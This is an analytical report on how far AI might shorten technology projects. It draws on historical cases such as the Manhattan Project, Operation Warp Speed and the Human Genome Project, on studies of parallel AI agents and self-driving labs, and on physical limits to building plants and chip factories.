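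Thought could still have mattered to the schedule despite that small share, since spending and calendar time are different measures. Physicists and chemists supplied calculations suggesting that a reactor was feasible, as well as a way to extract plutonium from irradiated uranium. The project had enough money to pursue several methods at once when nobody could yet rank them. Scherer notes that the order of their perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and that the centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941. Urgency removed delays in deciding. The first army officer in charge had put off buying a production site in Tennessee pending further study, but his successor, Leslie Groves, moved to obtain it within two days of taking over.

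Some steps still had to wait for others. Early on, physicists could not test whether uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction because they had no enriched samples. Later, however many designers the project had, it could not make a bomb until the plants had produced enough material, and in the autumn of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer's group of theorists doubled its estimate of the amount needed. Even the rival separation methods ended up partly in sequence, since the project combined gaseous diffusion with electromagnetic separation to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

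### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme, on 15 May 2020, aiming to have 300 million doses by January 2021. By late 2020 it had committed about $18 billion. It backed six candidates, two for each of three vaccine technologies, and paid companies to manufacture doses on a commercial scale while the trials were still running. Companies also began large late-stage trials before they had finished following volunteers from the early ones. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but the government ordered 100 million doses from it for $1.95 billion.

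Pfizer and Moderna both began their late-stage trials on 27 July and announced results on 9 and 16 November. Their vaccines received emergency authorisation on 11 and 18 December, about eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest earlier vaccine project, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Overlap can't account for all of that difference, because the technology and the approval route were different too.

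The trials contained waits that nobody could overlap. Volunteers received two injections three or four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. Moderna's first analysis used 95 cases among about 30,000 volunteers. The rising infection rate that autumn made those cases arrive sooner, and more volunteers could have done the same, but more statisticians could not. The regulator also wanted at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half the volunteers. Production also fell behind, and companies had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January.

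Moderna and its partners at the National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's sequence, because researchers had already spent years learning how to stabilise a surface protein on related viruses. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days, but one that did the earlier research quickly might have saved years. Companies also had the money to make doses they might have to throw away, and firms, volunteers and officials put this work first because it was urgent.

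Human planners chose to change the usual order of stages in both programmes, and it worked, but that is no evidence that AI would choose a better order. A forecaster should also be careful about crediting AI with overlap that any sufficiently rich and worried government could already pay for. AI could plausibly make overlap cheaper, for instance by quickly redesigning a plant when an experiment overturns an early guess, but the government would still have to pay for the scrapped plant.

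### When more people or money stop helping

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues, who stop their own work to teach them, and someone has to divide the tasks again. Everyone also has more people to consult, because doubling a team from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

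Suppose five programmers have three months of work left, or 15 person-months. Their manager adds five newcomers, and each of the original five spends a month doing nothing but training one of them. If the ten then share the work perfectly, they need another 1.5 months and finish half a month early. If training takes two months instead of one, they finish half a month late. Brooks's law therefore depends on when people join as well as how many, and the same five recruits might have helped a great deal at the start.

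Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, called a broader version of this problem "time compression diseconomies". For example, business students may not learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice as much of everything except time. Similarly, they claim that research spending at a given rate adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long. They write that this typically makes crash research programmes less effective than slower ones, and cite studies from the 1960s.

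Suppose know-how grows in proportion to time multiplied by the square root of the spending rate. To gain the same know-how in half the time, a firm must spend at four times the rate, which doubles the total cost. This is consistent with Nelson's example, because the second prototype there provides information about a different design instead of speeding up work on the same one.

Whether these diseconomies carry over to AI depends on what causes them. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) examines cycle time and limits on absorption as well as productivity. A student can absorb only so much in a week, for example, but AI might not share that limit. A crop that grows once a year has a fixed cycle, even for more capable farmers. Dierickx and Cool don't assert that every kind of know-how behaves this way, so the penalty for haste needs to be checked for each stage,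 as the serial fraction does.

Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995), in *Accelerating adaptive processes*, tested whether two approaches to hurrying a project were associated with faster development. The first, which they call compression, assumes that the steps are well known and squeezes them together. The second, which they call experiential, assumes that the path is uncertain and relies on trying things out. They surveyed 36 computer firms around the world about two development projects each, one major and one minor, and sent researchers to check the answers.

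Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found that overlapping the steps, involving suppliers and using computer-aided design went with a fast pace only in mature parts of the industry. In the sample as a whole, projects moved faster with repeated design iterations, extensive testing, frequent milestones, a powerful leader and a team drawn from several functions. Planning and rewards for meeting the schedule did not speed projects up. These are correlations from a survey, and firms may have chosen their methods to suit projects that were already likely to be quick or slow. Still, they give reason to doubt that overlap works equally well everywhere, because projects involving new technology are usually more uncertain than those in mature parts of an industry. They also suggest that AI could help more by making each round of design and testing cheaper than by drawing up a better schedule.

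### Parallelization technology

Adding AI workers may run into similar limits. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that standard models of automated research overlook such limits. A company can make twice as many robots by doubling all the inputs and repeating the same process. But if it doubles its researchers and they duplicate each other's work, it gets two copies of one blueprint, and the second is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

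Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount that the available parallelization technology can put to use. If the tools in his robot factory let only 50 engineers work usefully at once, any others mostly duplicate their work. An accurate simulator would raise this limit, but developing such tools is itself a research problem.

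What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs, the usual result survives, and progress can accelerate explosively.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

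Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. That supports the view that stages took as long as they did because thought was scarce. But it also means the past provides little evidence about how much a shortage of ways to organise researchers can slow progress, and AI could make that the more important constraint by multiplying the researchers.

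Trammell argues that AI workers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and the same information about the project, so they need no years of education or onboarding. This would remove much of the training time behind Brooks's law. Copies can also share code and experiment logs directly, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Today's copies are much less varied in their thinking than a human team, although developers could eventually make them more varied. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The similarity between copies also weakens Nelson's case for parallel attempts, which assumes that one design's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

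Trammell expects these advantages to greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, but not without limit. Some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and extra machines only allow more experiments to run at the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* goes further and argues that producing new insights is fundamentally serial, so faster thinking helps but extra copies don't.

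Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change when this happens. The time is fixed because progress on any problem also slows as the easy improvements run out, and that slowdown would otherwise look like a failure to work in parallel.

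### Experiments with more AI agents

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Agensh*, though with software instead of AI research. They gave groups of AI agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch, with no manager to assign the work. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. In half-hourly checks, a group of 8 agents first exceeded 30 percent at 90 minutes and a group of 128 at 30 minutes, so sixteen times as many agents were roughly three times as fast.

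Larger teams did worse in a study with a smaller model and different tasks, such as speeding up graphics-chip code and formalising a mathematical proof. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on every task the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result kept, beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent.

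Wang and colleagues explain this with a statistical version of Nelson's argument. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten independent attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so each tenfold increase adds less. Teams of ten start from a higher mean because their members share discoveries, and running ten teams keeps most of the benefit of variety. The teams' advantage is largest where a lone agent rarely succeeds. On the proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55. This result is evidence against the strictest claim, that more copies can't help with hard intellectual work, although formalising a known proof requires less novelty than finding one.

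The apparent benefit of teamwork can come mostly from making up for a single agent that stops checking too soon. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that could delegate to helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, helpers raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent stopped at 47 percent and an agent with helpers reached 77 percent. But a single agent reached 75 percent when instructed to study the original program's behaviour first. A newer model reached 88 percent alone, and helpers added only two points.

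*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test to Trammell's own example. Agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, and four agents working separately did no better on average than one. However, the four split a budget equal to the single agent's, so each did only about a quarter of the work. If they ran at the same time and had enough machines, they may have reached the same result in much less time, which is what matters for forecasting durations. A team of four did improve on the single agent's result when its members shared their work and periodically discarded everything except the best version so far. As Trammell's argument would predict, better organisation helped where adding agents alone had not.

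A shortage of machines for running experiments can limit the useful size of a team before coordination does. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for long-running research, advises users to work out how many experiments can run at once and use only enough agents to keep the machines busy.

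## How many experiments are needed and how fast they can run

Better scheduling shortens a project without changing how long any experiment takes. The experimental stage itself would shrink if AI-led teams needed fewer experiments than human teams, or could run each one faster. Writers debated both possibilities well before today's AI systems.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He objected to it in *Thinkism* (2008), published on his website, The Technium. He was answering forecasts in which an AI smarter than people works out how to design proteins within hours, orders some by post and has working nanotechnology a few days later.

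Kelly accepted that such an AI could exist and would speed up science. But he thought nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading every paper and thinking hard, because much of the necessary data isn't in the papers. It has to come from experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expected simulated cells to run much faster than real ones, but researchers would still have to check the simulations against real cells, at the real cells' pace.

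This argument makes one claim about how much new data a goal requires and another about how fast the world can supply it. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post in reply, disputes both. Against the first, it cites inventions that came long after their ingredients were available. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, for example, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. Such cases suggest people can overlook what their data and materials already allow, though they don't show how often this happens.

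On the second claim, *Think Twice* says experimentation can be sped up by running experiments faster and more efficiently, running more of them in parallel, and choosing more useful ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also says physical experiments will still be needed to verify models, so its disagreement with Kelly is about how many experiments are needed and how much time they will take.

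### A longer list of methods

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It has a fuller list of ways that thinking can replace time spent on experiments. Each fails under a particular condition.

| Method | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in old data | The old data doesn't contain it |
| Use a faster test that is equally reliable | Only the slow test can show that the fast one is reliable |
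| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | The tests are all wrong in the same way |
| Combine several tests in one complicated experiment | The effects interact too much to separate |
| Build a device that runs experiments faster | Building it takes longer than it saves |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | The truth isn't among the guesses, or covering them all costs too much |

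Kelly's protein scenario turned out to include a good example of the first method. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins, but it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over five decades.

Combined tests can save time. Suppose one of eight ingredients spoils a mixture. A chemist can find it in three rounds by testing half of the remaining ingredients each time, or in one round by making three mixtures at once, each with a different set of four ingredients, and seeing which ones spoil. The one-round method fails if two ingredients spoil the mixture only in combination.

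It helps to write the time as

experimental time = rounds × (process time + other time).

A round is a set of experiments that run at the same time, followed by a decision about what to try next. Its duration consists of process time and other time. Process time is how long the process being studied takes in the cells, metals or stars. Other time includes choosing and preparing experiments, waiting for equipment and analysing results. Old data, better choices of experiment and larger batches reduce the number of rounds. Robots and fast analysis reduce the other time, but reducing process time requires a different kind of test.

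### General relativity

If Anyone Builds It supports its list with the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to the supplement, eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data, but the wait delayed no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right. It had explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

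The eight-year figure is misleading. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and British astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, three and a half years later. A gap of eight years would start in 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction that the Sun would bend starlight half as much as the final theory says. If the outbreak of war had not disrupted the German expedition to the 1914 eclipse in Russia, good photographs would have contradicted that prediction. So for more than half of the eight years, confirmation had to wait for Einstein to finish the theory. This history supports the supplement's general view that thought is scarce better than the supplement's own account does.

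The evidence available before the eclipse was also less one-sided than the supplement suggests. Daniel Kennefick, in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), describes most astronomers as sceptical of general relativity or openly hostile to it. Two experts, one of them Charles St. John, had failed to find the shift in the Sun's spectrum that the theory predicted. Arthur Eddington, who led one of the two eclipse expeditions and favoured the theory, called their result "rather a severe blow" in December 1918. St. John reversed his verdict after the eclipse. A better reasoner might have trusted the evidence from Mercury's orbit over the faulty spectral measurements, but would still have had good reason to want another test.

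Nobody could change the date of that test. As *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) recounts, the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, pointed out in March 1917 that the 1919 eclipse would take place in front of the Hyades, a cluster with many bright stars. After the eclipse, the team in Brazil stayed for two months to photograph the same stars without the Sun nearby. The team reached England on 25 August, and Dyson announced the results on 6 November. More staff could have measured the photographs sooner, but they could not have shortened the wait for the Sun to move away from the stars. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) reports that observers confirmed the result at an eclipse in 1922 and at later ones.

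The supplement is right that other tests can be quicker. A clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 millionths of a second a day on a clock on the ground, so anyone with a satellite and an atomic clock can test general relativity within a day. In 1919 nobody had either, so running this test would have meant building both first.

Engineers fitted a GPS test satellite, launched in 1977, with a correction for relativity that they could switch on. They ran its clock uncorrected for about 20 days, saw that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched on the correction. The supplement incorrectly says that they programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one using Einstein's theory and one not. The example still illustrates the last method in the table, since the engineers could launch before everyone agreed about the physics.

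### The Human Genome Project

The supplement's other example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. According to the supplement, researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment.

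The dates and the budget are about right. The Human Genome Project ran for twelve and a half years, from October 1990 to April 2003, about 1.2 times as fast as planned. But researchers produced most of the sequence in the 15 months or so before June 2000, when they announced a draft covering about 90 percent of the genome. They spent much of the last two years closing gaps and correcting errors. About 8 percent of the genome remained unread until 2022, because much of that portion consists of long repeats that the older machines could not piece together.

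Better machines, more money and competition arrived almost together, so we can't reliably tell from this history how much each one sped up the sequencing of the human genome. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a manufacturer of sequencing machines announced a private company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years using a new automated machine that could process 96 samples at a time. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, increased its funding for the public project. By autumn the project's American leaders had moved their target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and the public laboratories later bought large numbers of new machines too.

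The order of events is some evidence that competition mattered. The leaders adopted the earlier date before the new machines had produced much sequence, so part of the old schedule was probably a choice about spending and urgency. However, they could hardly have met the new date with the old machines. The surge was also partly planned, since the original scheme set aside the early years for mapping and lowering the cost of sequencing.

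All this fits the supplement's claim that people notice bottlenecks and work on them. It is weaker evidence about Kelly's examples, because laboratories can read millions of pieces of DNA at the same time and each piece is quick to read, whereas an experiment on ageing can't be divided up that way.

### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

Kelly doubted that simulation could remove the need for slow tests. The best-known attempt to replace such tests with simulation involves nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Divider, 30 years later* reports that the United States carried out its 1,054th and last test explosion on 23 September 1992. The country now assesses its weapons every year using simulations, smaller experiments and inspections of parts, according to a former government chief scientist in NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*.

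*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how the change came about. Victor Reis had led the planning as a senior official at the Department of Energy. His team wanted, within ten years, computers 10,000 times as fast as the best available in 1993. It also proposed new laboratories for partial tests, such as imploding a harmless substitute metal or a quantity of plutonium too small to explode. The team put the cost at $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as the testing programme.

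The simulations replaced explosions, but scientists still need data to check their codes. They use reanalysed records of the earlier explosions and results from the new partial tests. Their goal has also been easier than that of most technology projects, because they mainly have to keep existing designs working. Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015) reported that officials believed they understood the weapons better than when they were exploding them. They may well be right, but they were speaking at a celebration of their own programme, and no explosion has tested the claim.

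The same laboratories had less success where they lacked such records. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to compress a small capsule of fuel until it fuses. The best codes available when it was planned suggested that the capsule would ignite, but the facility began operating in 2009 and did not achieve ignition until December 2022. Reis and colleagues explain that tiny flaws distorted the capsule far more than anyone had appreciated, and that even a supporting membrane 110 billionths of a metre thick made a difference. Researchers learned this from experiments, helped by better instruments and more detailed simulations.

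The weapons scientists did shorten one process time. To learn how plutonium changes over decades, they mixed in plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the weapons material and so ages the metal sooner. Many experts had expected helium bubbles to merge into large voids and weaken the metal, but nobody had observed this by 2016. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most plutonium cores would last at least 85 years. Reis and colleagues caution that data on aged plutonium under the full force of an implosion remained incomplete.

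### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory, or self-driving lab, uses software to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many fewer experiments these labs need to reach a given result. The median reduction was a factor of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

Most of these comparisons were with random choices or an even grid, which a skilled scientist would usually beat. Only one of the factors comes from comparing a learning algorithm directly with people. The task was a simple one, finding the best temperature for making a material, and experts needed 13 or 14 trials while the algorithm needed 10. In a harder task with ten adjustable conditions, 50 expert chemists got 15 percent higher yields than the algorithm in the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken their average by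 the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the algorithms' advantage tends to grow with the number of conditions.

Running fewer experiments doesn't always save time. In a search for tough plastic structures, an algorithm needed about 33 experiments, 18 times fewer than testing a full grid of 600 designs. Choosing them one at a time would take about 33 rounds, while a laboratory that could test 100 designs at once would finish the whole grid in six. Choosing experiments well saves the most time when they are expensive or equipment is scarce, and less when a laboratory can run them all at once.

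Other reports measure time directly. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60, a factor of 12, although nobody ran the 60-week version. Chemists also used their own knowledge to correct the software's model. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes new materials, runs its cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But the laboratory had to correct its best-known paper, from 2023, after other scientists questioned whether its materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Its cycle speed therefore doesn't show that it makes reliable discoveries 100 times as fast.

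*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, gives the most detailed account. They connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to make a fluorescent protein cheaply in a mixture of broken-open cells. Over six rounds, the system tested 29,527 recipes and reduced the cost by 40 percent, from a previous best of $698 per gram to $422.

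The six rounds took six months. Each reaction was meant to incubate for 20 hours, so if all the reactions in a round had run together, incubation for the six rounds would have taken five days, less than 3 percent of the total. Staff spent some of the remaining time reformulating ingredients that the robots could not dispense accurately, buying chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested, and improving the DNA and the cell extract between the second and third rounds of redesign. Faster robots and suppliers could therefore have shortened the project greatly, even if the reactions took just as long.

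This experiment doesn't measure a speed-up over people, because no human team attempted the same task alongside GPT-5. GPT-5 also didn't find all the savings alone, since halfway through the researchers gave it internet access and the paper that described the previous best recipe. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that setting the new record took three rounds and two months from that point, and that the result covers a single protein.

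### The validation bottleneck

If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, experiments will take up a growing share of project time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) reports that this is already happening in most fields outside mathematics and computer science, where computers can do much of the checking. It says that automated laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields, and that even they must wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish.

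In one of its examples, a team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents, produced the same explanation within two days and ranked it first of five. José Penadés, who led the team, thought that having this explanation at the start would have saved years. It would not have saved the whole decade, because the team would still have had to show that the first explanation was right and the other four were wrong.

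Part of this bottleneck is a shortage of places to do experiments. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in shared facilities, and it recommends that governments pay for more capacity. The wait for a facility falls outside the serial fraction, because money can shorten it even if nothing can make the cells grow faster.

### Cheap tests and results in patients

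In another of Google DeepMind's examples, a Stanford researcher chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of his drugs helped human liver cells in the laboratory, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This looks like a gain from choosing experiments better, though five drugs is a very small sample, and success in liver cells is only a proxy for success in patients.

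Such proxies often mislead. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) found that across various fields of medicine, only 5 percent of treatments tested in animals gain approval for use in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* looked at 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, 20 percent of which led to human trials. Of 83 drugs that reached trials and had clear enough records, 3 were outright successes for the injury studied. Some of the others may have stopped for lack of money, and 29 had approval for a different use, so these figures overstate how often the animal results were wrong.

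*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) explains why faster testing can't easily make up for a poor proxy. It measures a proxy's quality by its correlation with results in patients, where 1 means the proxy ranks drugs perfectly and 0 means it is useless. In the paper's model, a change of 0.1 in that correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates that researchers screen.

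In a simplified version where scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 candidates scores on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and benefit to patients is 0.5, that candidate's expected benefit is half as large, at 1.6 standard deviations. If researchers screen 10,000 candidates but the correlation falls to 0.4, the best score rises to 3.9 and the expected benefit drops to 1.5. Repeating each test doesn't help, because the correlation already assumes unlimited repetition. This is a serious problem for the supplement's proposal to run many quick, unreliable tests, which works only if their errors differ enough to cancel out.

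The history of drug development seems to support this. The number of drug-like molecules that chemists could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that good disease models lead to good treatments and are then no longer needed, which leaves researchers with the diseases whose models are poor. Costs have also risen for other reasons.

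Quick proxies are still valuable for deciding what to test next. In the simulated drug programmes of *DrugGym*, using a computer model to score 20 molecules for every one tested raised the success rate from 7 to 73 percent, with a budget of 200 molecules. These successes were simulated, so the result supports using quick scores to choose which molecules to make, but it is little evidence that the scores can predict what those molecules do in patients.

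An AI that designed better proxies could save far more time than one that ran poor proxies faster. But researchers have to compare a new proxy with results in patients before they can rely on it, and for bone density in osteoporosis that took 12 years. AI might do the comparison quickly if old trials already contain the necessary results, but otherwise researchers have to wait for new trials.

### What ignorance adds to experimental time

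The number of rounds a project needs depends mostly on how much its developers don't know, while the shortest time each round can take depends on the process under study. In the invented ten-year project, suppose the three years of experiments consist of twelve three-month rounds, each including one month of process time. If AI halves the number of rounds and cuts the rest of each round from two months to half a month, the experiments take 6 × 1.5 = 9 months instead of 36. Total process time falls from twelve months to six, even though each round still needs one month of it, so it would be wrong to treat all twelve months as fixed.

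If one of the three years is instead a single durability test, the speed-up is 2 rather than 4. The other two years are eight rounds of three months, which the same improvements reduce to 4 × 1.5 = 6 months, so the experiments take 18 months in total. Further improvements in thinking could never bring that total below a year while the plan includes the durability test.

Even the year might eventually be shortened. Weapons scientists could speed up the ageing of plutonium because they knew that radioactive decay does much of the damage and knew how to increase it. Nobody understands human ageing nearly as well, so researchers testing whether a treatment prevents fractures over five years still have to follow patients for about that long.

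## Building plants and making things: the shortest times physics and present tools allow

In the invented project, building a plant and starting production after the experiments took 2.5 of the ten years. For each part of that work, a forecaster can look for a floor, the shortest time it can take. Some floors depend on natural processes, such as how fast a chemical reaction runs, how fast heat leaves a block of steel, or how long a cell takes to divide. Cells that divide once a day need ten days to multiply about a thousandfold, whether people or AI run the project. Other floors depend on present tools and supplies. A machine maker may have a full order book, or a region may have too few pipefitters. These limits can constrain a project already under way just as much, but they ease when somebody builds more machines or trains more people.

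### Calculating a floor from a process's own rates

Copper refining shows how to calculate a natural floor. Refiners pass a current through a bath, and copper leaves an impure plate and settles on a clean one. Each atom needs two electrons, so the current fixes how fast the clean plate thickens:

thickness per second = jM / (2Fρ),

where j is the current per square metre, M the mass of a mole of copper, F the charge on a mole of electrons and ρ the density of copper. A typical current of 300 amperes per square metre adds just under a millimetre a day, so a plate 7 millimetres thick takes about a week.

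Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also allows a week for this step in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026). More current would speed it up, but the copper would then grow in branches instead of a smooth sheet. A refiner could lift out one-millimetre plates after a day and would then have to handle seven times as many. Chemistry therefore limits how fast the copper thickens, but the week also depends on how thick a plate the refiner wants.

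Plant construction seems to be much further from its shortest possible time. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how quickly abundant robots could build an aluminium smelting cell, a steel shell that holds molten salt and carbon electrodes. Making the materials takes a day or two, and assembly takes a week or two. Heating the lining slowly enough not to crack it then takes another week or two. Binder puts the total for the hottest plants at up to five weeks. His *The AI industrial explosion part 2* puts today's best practice for a large industrial facility at about six months from groundbreaking to operation, and most factories at one to two years. Even the best practice takes about five times the estimated minimum. However, nobody has built such a plant in five weeks, and of the three steps, only the slow heating has an obvious physical limit.

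### Chip factories

A leading-edge chip factory is one of the hardest plants to build. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reports figures from Exyte, a company that has worked on close to 300 chip factories in 30 years. A large factory costs over $20 billion and takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. It can hold 2,000 machines, with an average of 50 connections each to pipes, cables and other services.

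| Place | Average from groundbreaking to production, 1990–2020 | Exyte's recent figure, including permits and design |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | – |
| South Korea | 20 months | – |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 19–20 months |
| United States | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia | 26 months | – |
| Europe | – | 34 months |

The older averages, which TrendForce reports in days, come from a study of 635 factories by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The two columns measure different periods, because CSET counted from the start of digging and Exyte counted from permits and design. According to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, its 19-month average for Taiwan ends when the builders hand over the factory, whereas its American figure runs until wafer production can start. The real gap between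 Taiwan and the United States may therefore be somewhat smaller than a factor of two.

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte thinks experience is one of the main reasons for the gap. He says Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the details found on Western ones because the workers there build such factories every day and don't need them. Exyte also blames permits and a shortage of skilled trades, and Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* adds that American crews don't build around the clock. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* calls for regulatory support and better infrastructure. The machines inside are similar everywhere, so physics can't explain why a factory takes so much longer to build in Arizona than in Taiwan, and a good part of the American time isn't needed even with present tools.

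An AI could supply some of the missing experience by planning the work in detail and guiding less practised crews. Exyte already sells "virtual commissioning", in which engineers run a digital model of the factory to find problems before construction. Exyte reports savings in energy and money from a German factory, so it is less clear how many months the method saves.

The machines make up over 80 percent of the cost, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors in April 2026 that the company was bringing forward all the equipment deliveries it could. Better planning can get one buyer its machines sooner, but another buyer then waits longer unless the suppliers expand.

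After the machines arrive, the owner has to install and test them. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* reports that crews at TSMC's second Arizona factory finish the building and its internal systems, check that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, and only then move in the production machines. Installing and tuning a machine can take only hours or days, but according to SemiWiki, Wei has said that certification usually comes about a year after the equipment is moved in. TSMC had finished construction by April 2026 and planned to begin volume production in the second half of 2027.

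SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that building a chip factory takes two to three years and raising its output takes another one to two. In July he said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the whole lead time for a new generation of chips, including developing the technology, is five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Using the middle of each range, building the factory and raising its output take four of the six years. If AI developed the technology instantly and changed nothing else, the whole process would be at most 1.5 times as fast.

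Wei has a commercial reason to discourage newcomers, and TSMC has found ways to add capacity faster. It is converting machines from making an older generation of chips to making a newer one, which adds capacity without a new building. By October it had moved the start of volume production in Arizona from 2028 to the third quarter of 2027. Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of that month's investor call, also reports that TSMC announced another factory in Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years from announcement to production, although the company may have started preparing earlier.

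### Building more builders

So far we have treated the supply of builders and machines as fixed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI-controlled robots could do all physical work, they could build more robots and factories, which would build still more.

Whether building more robots first would shorten a project depends on how quickly they can double their number and on the size of the job. Suppose the existing robots can double their number in a year and would need eight years to finish a job that any number of robots can share. If they first multiply for n years, the project takes n + 8/2ⁿ years. That is five years for n = 1 and four for n = 2 or 3, but 4.5 for n = 4, because the fourth year of multiplying saves only half a year of work. A job that would take the existing robots only one year isn't worth delaying at all. But if the robots could double every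 16 days, they could finish that job in under three months by doubling four times first.

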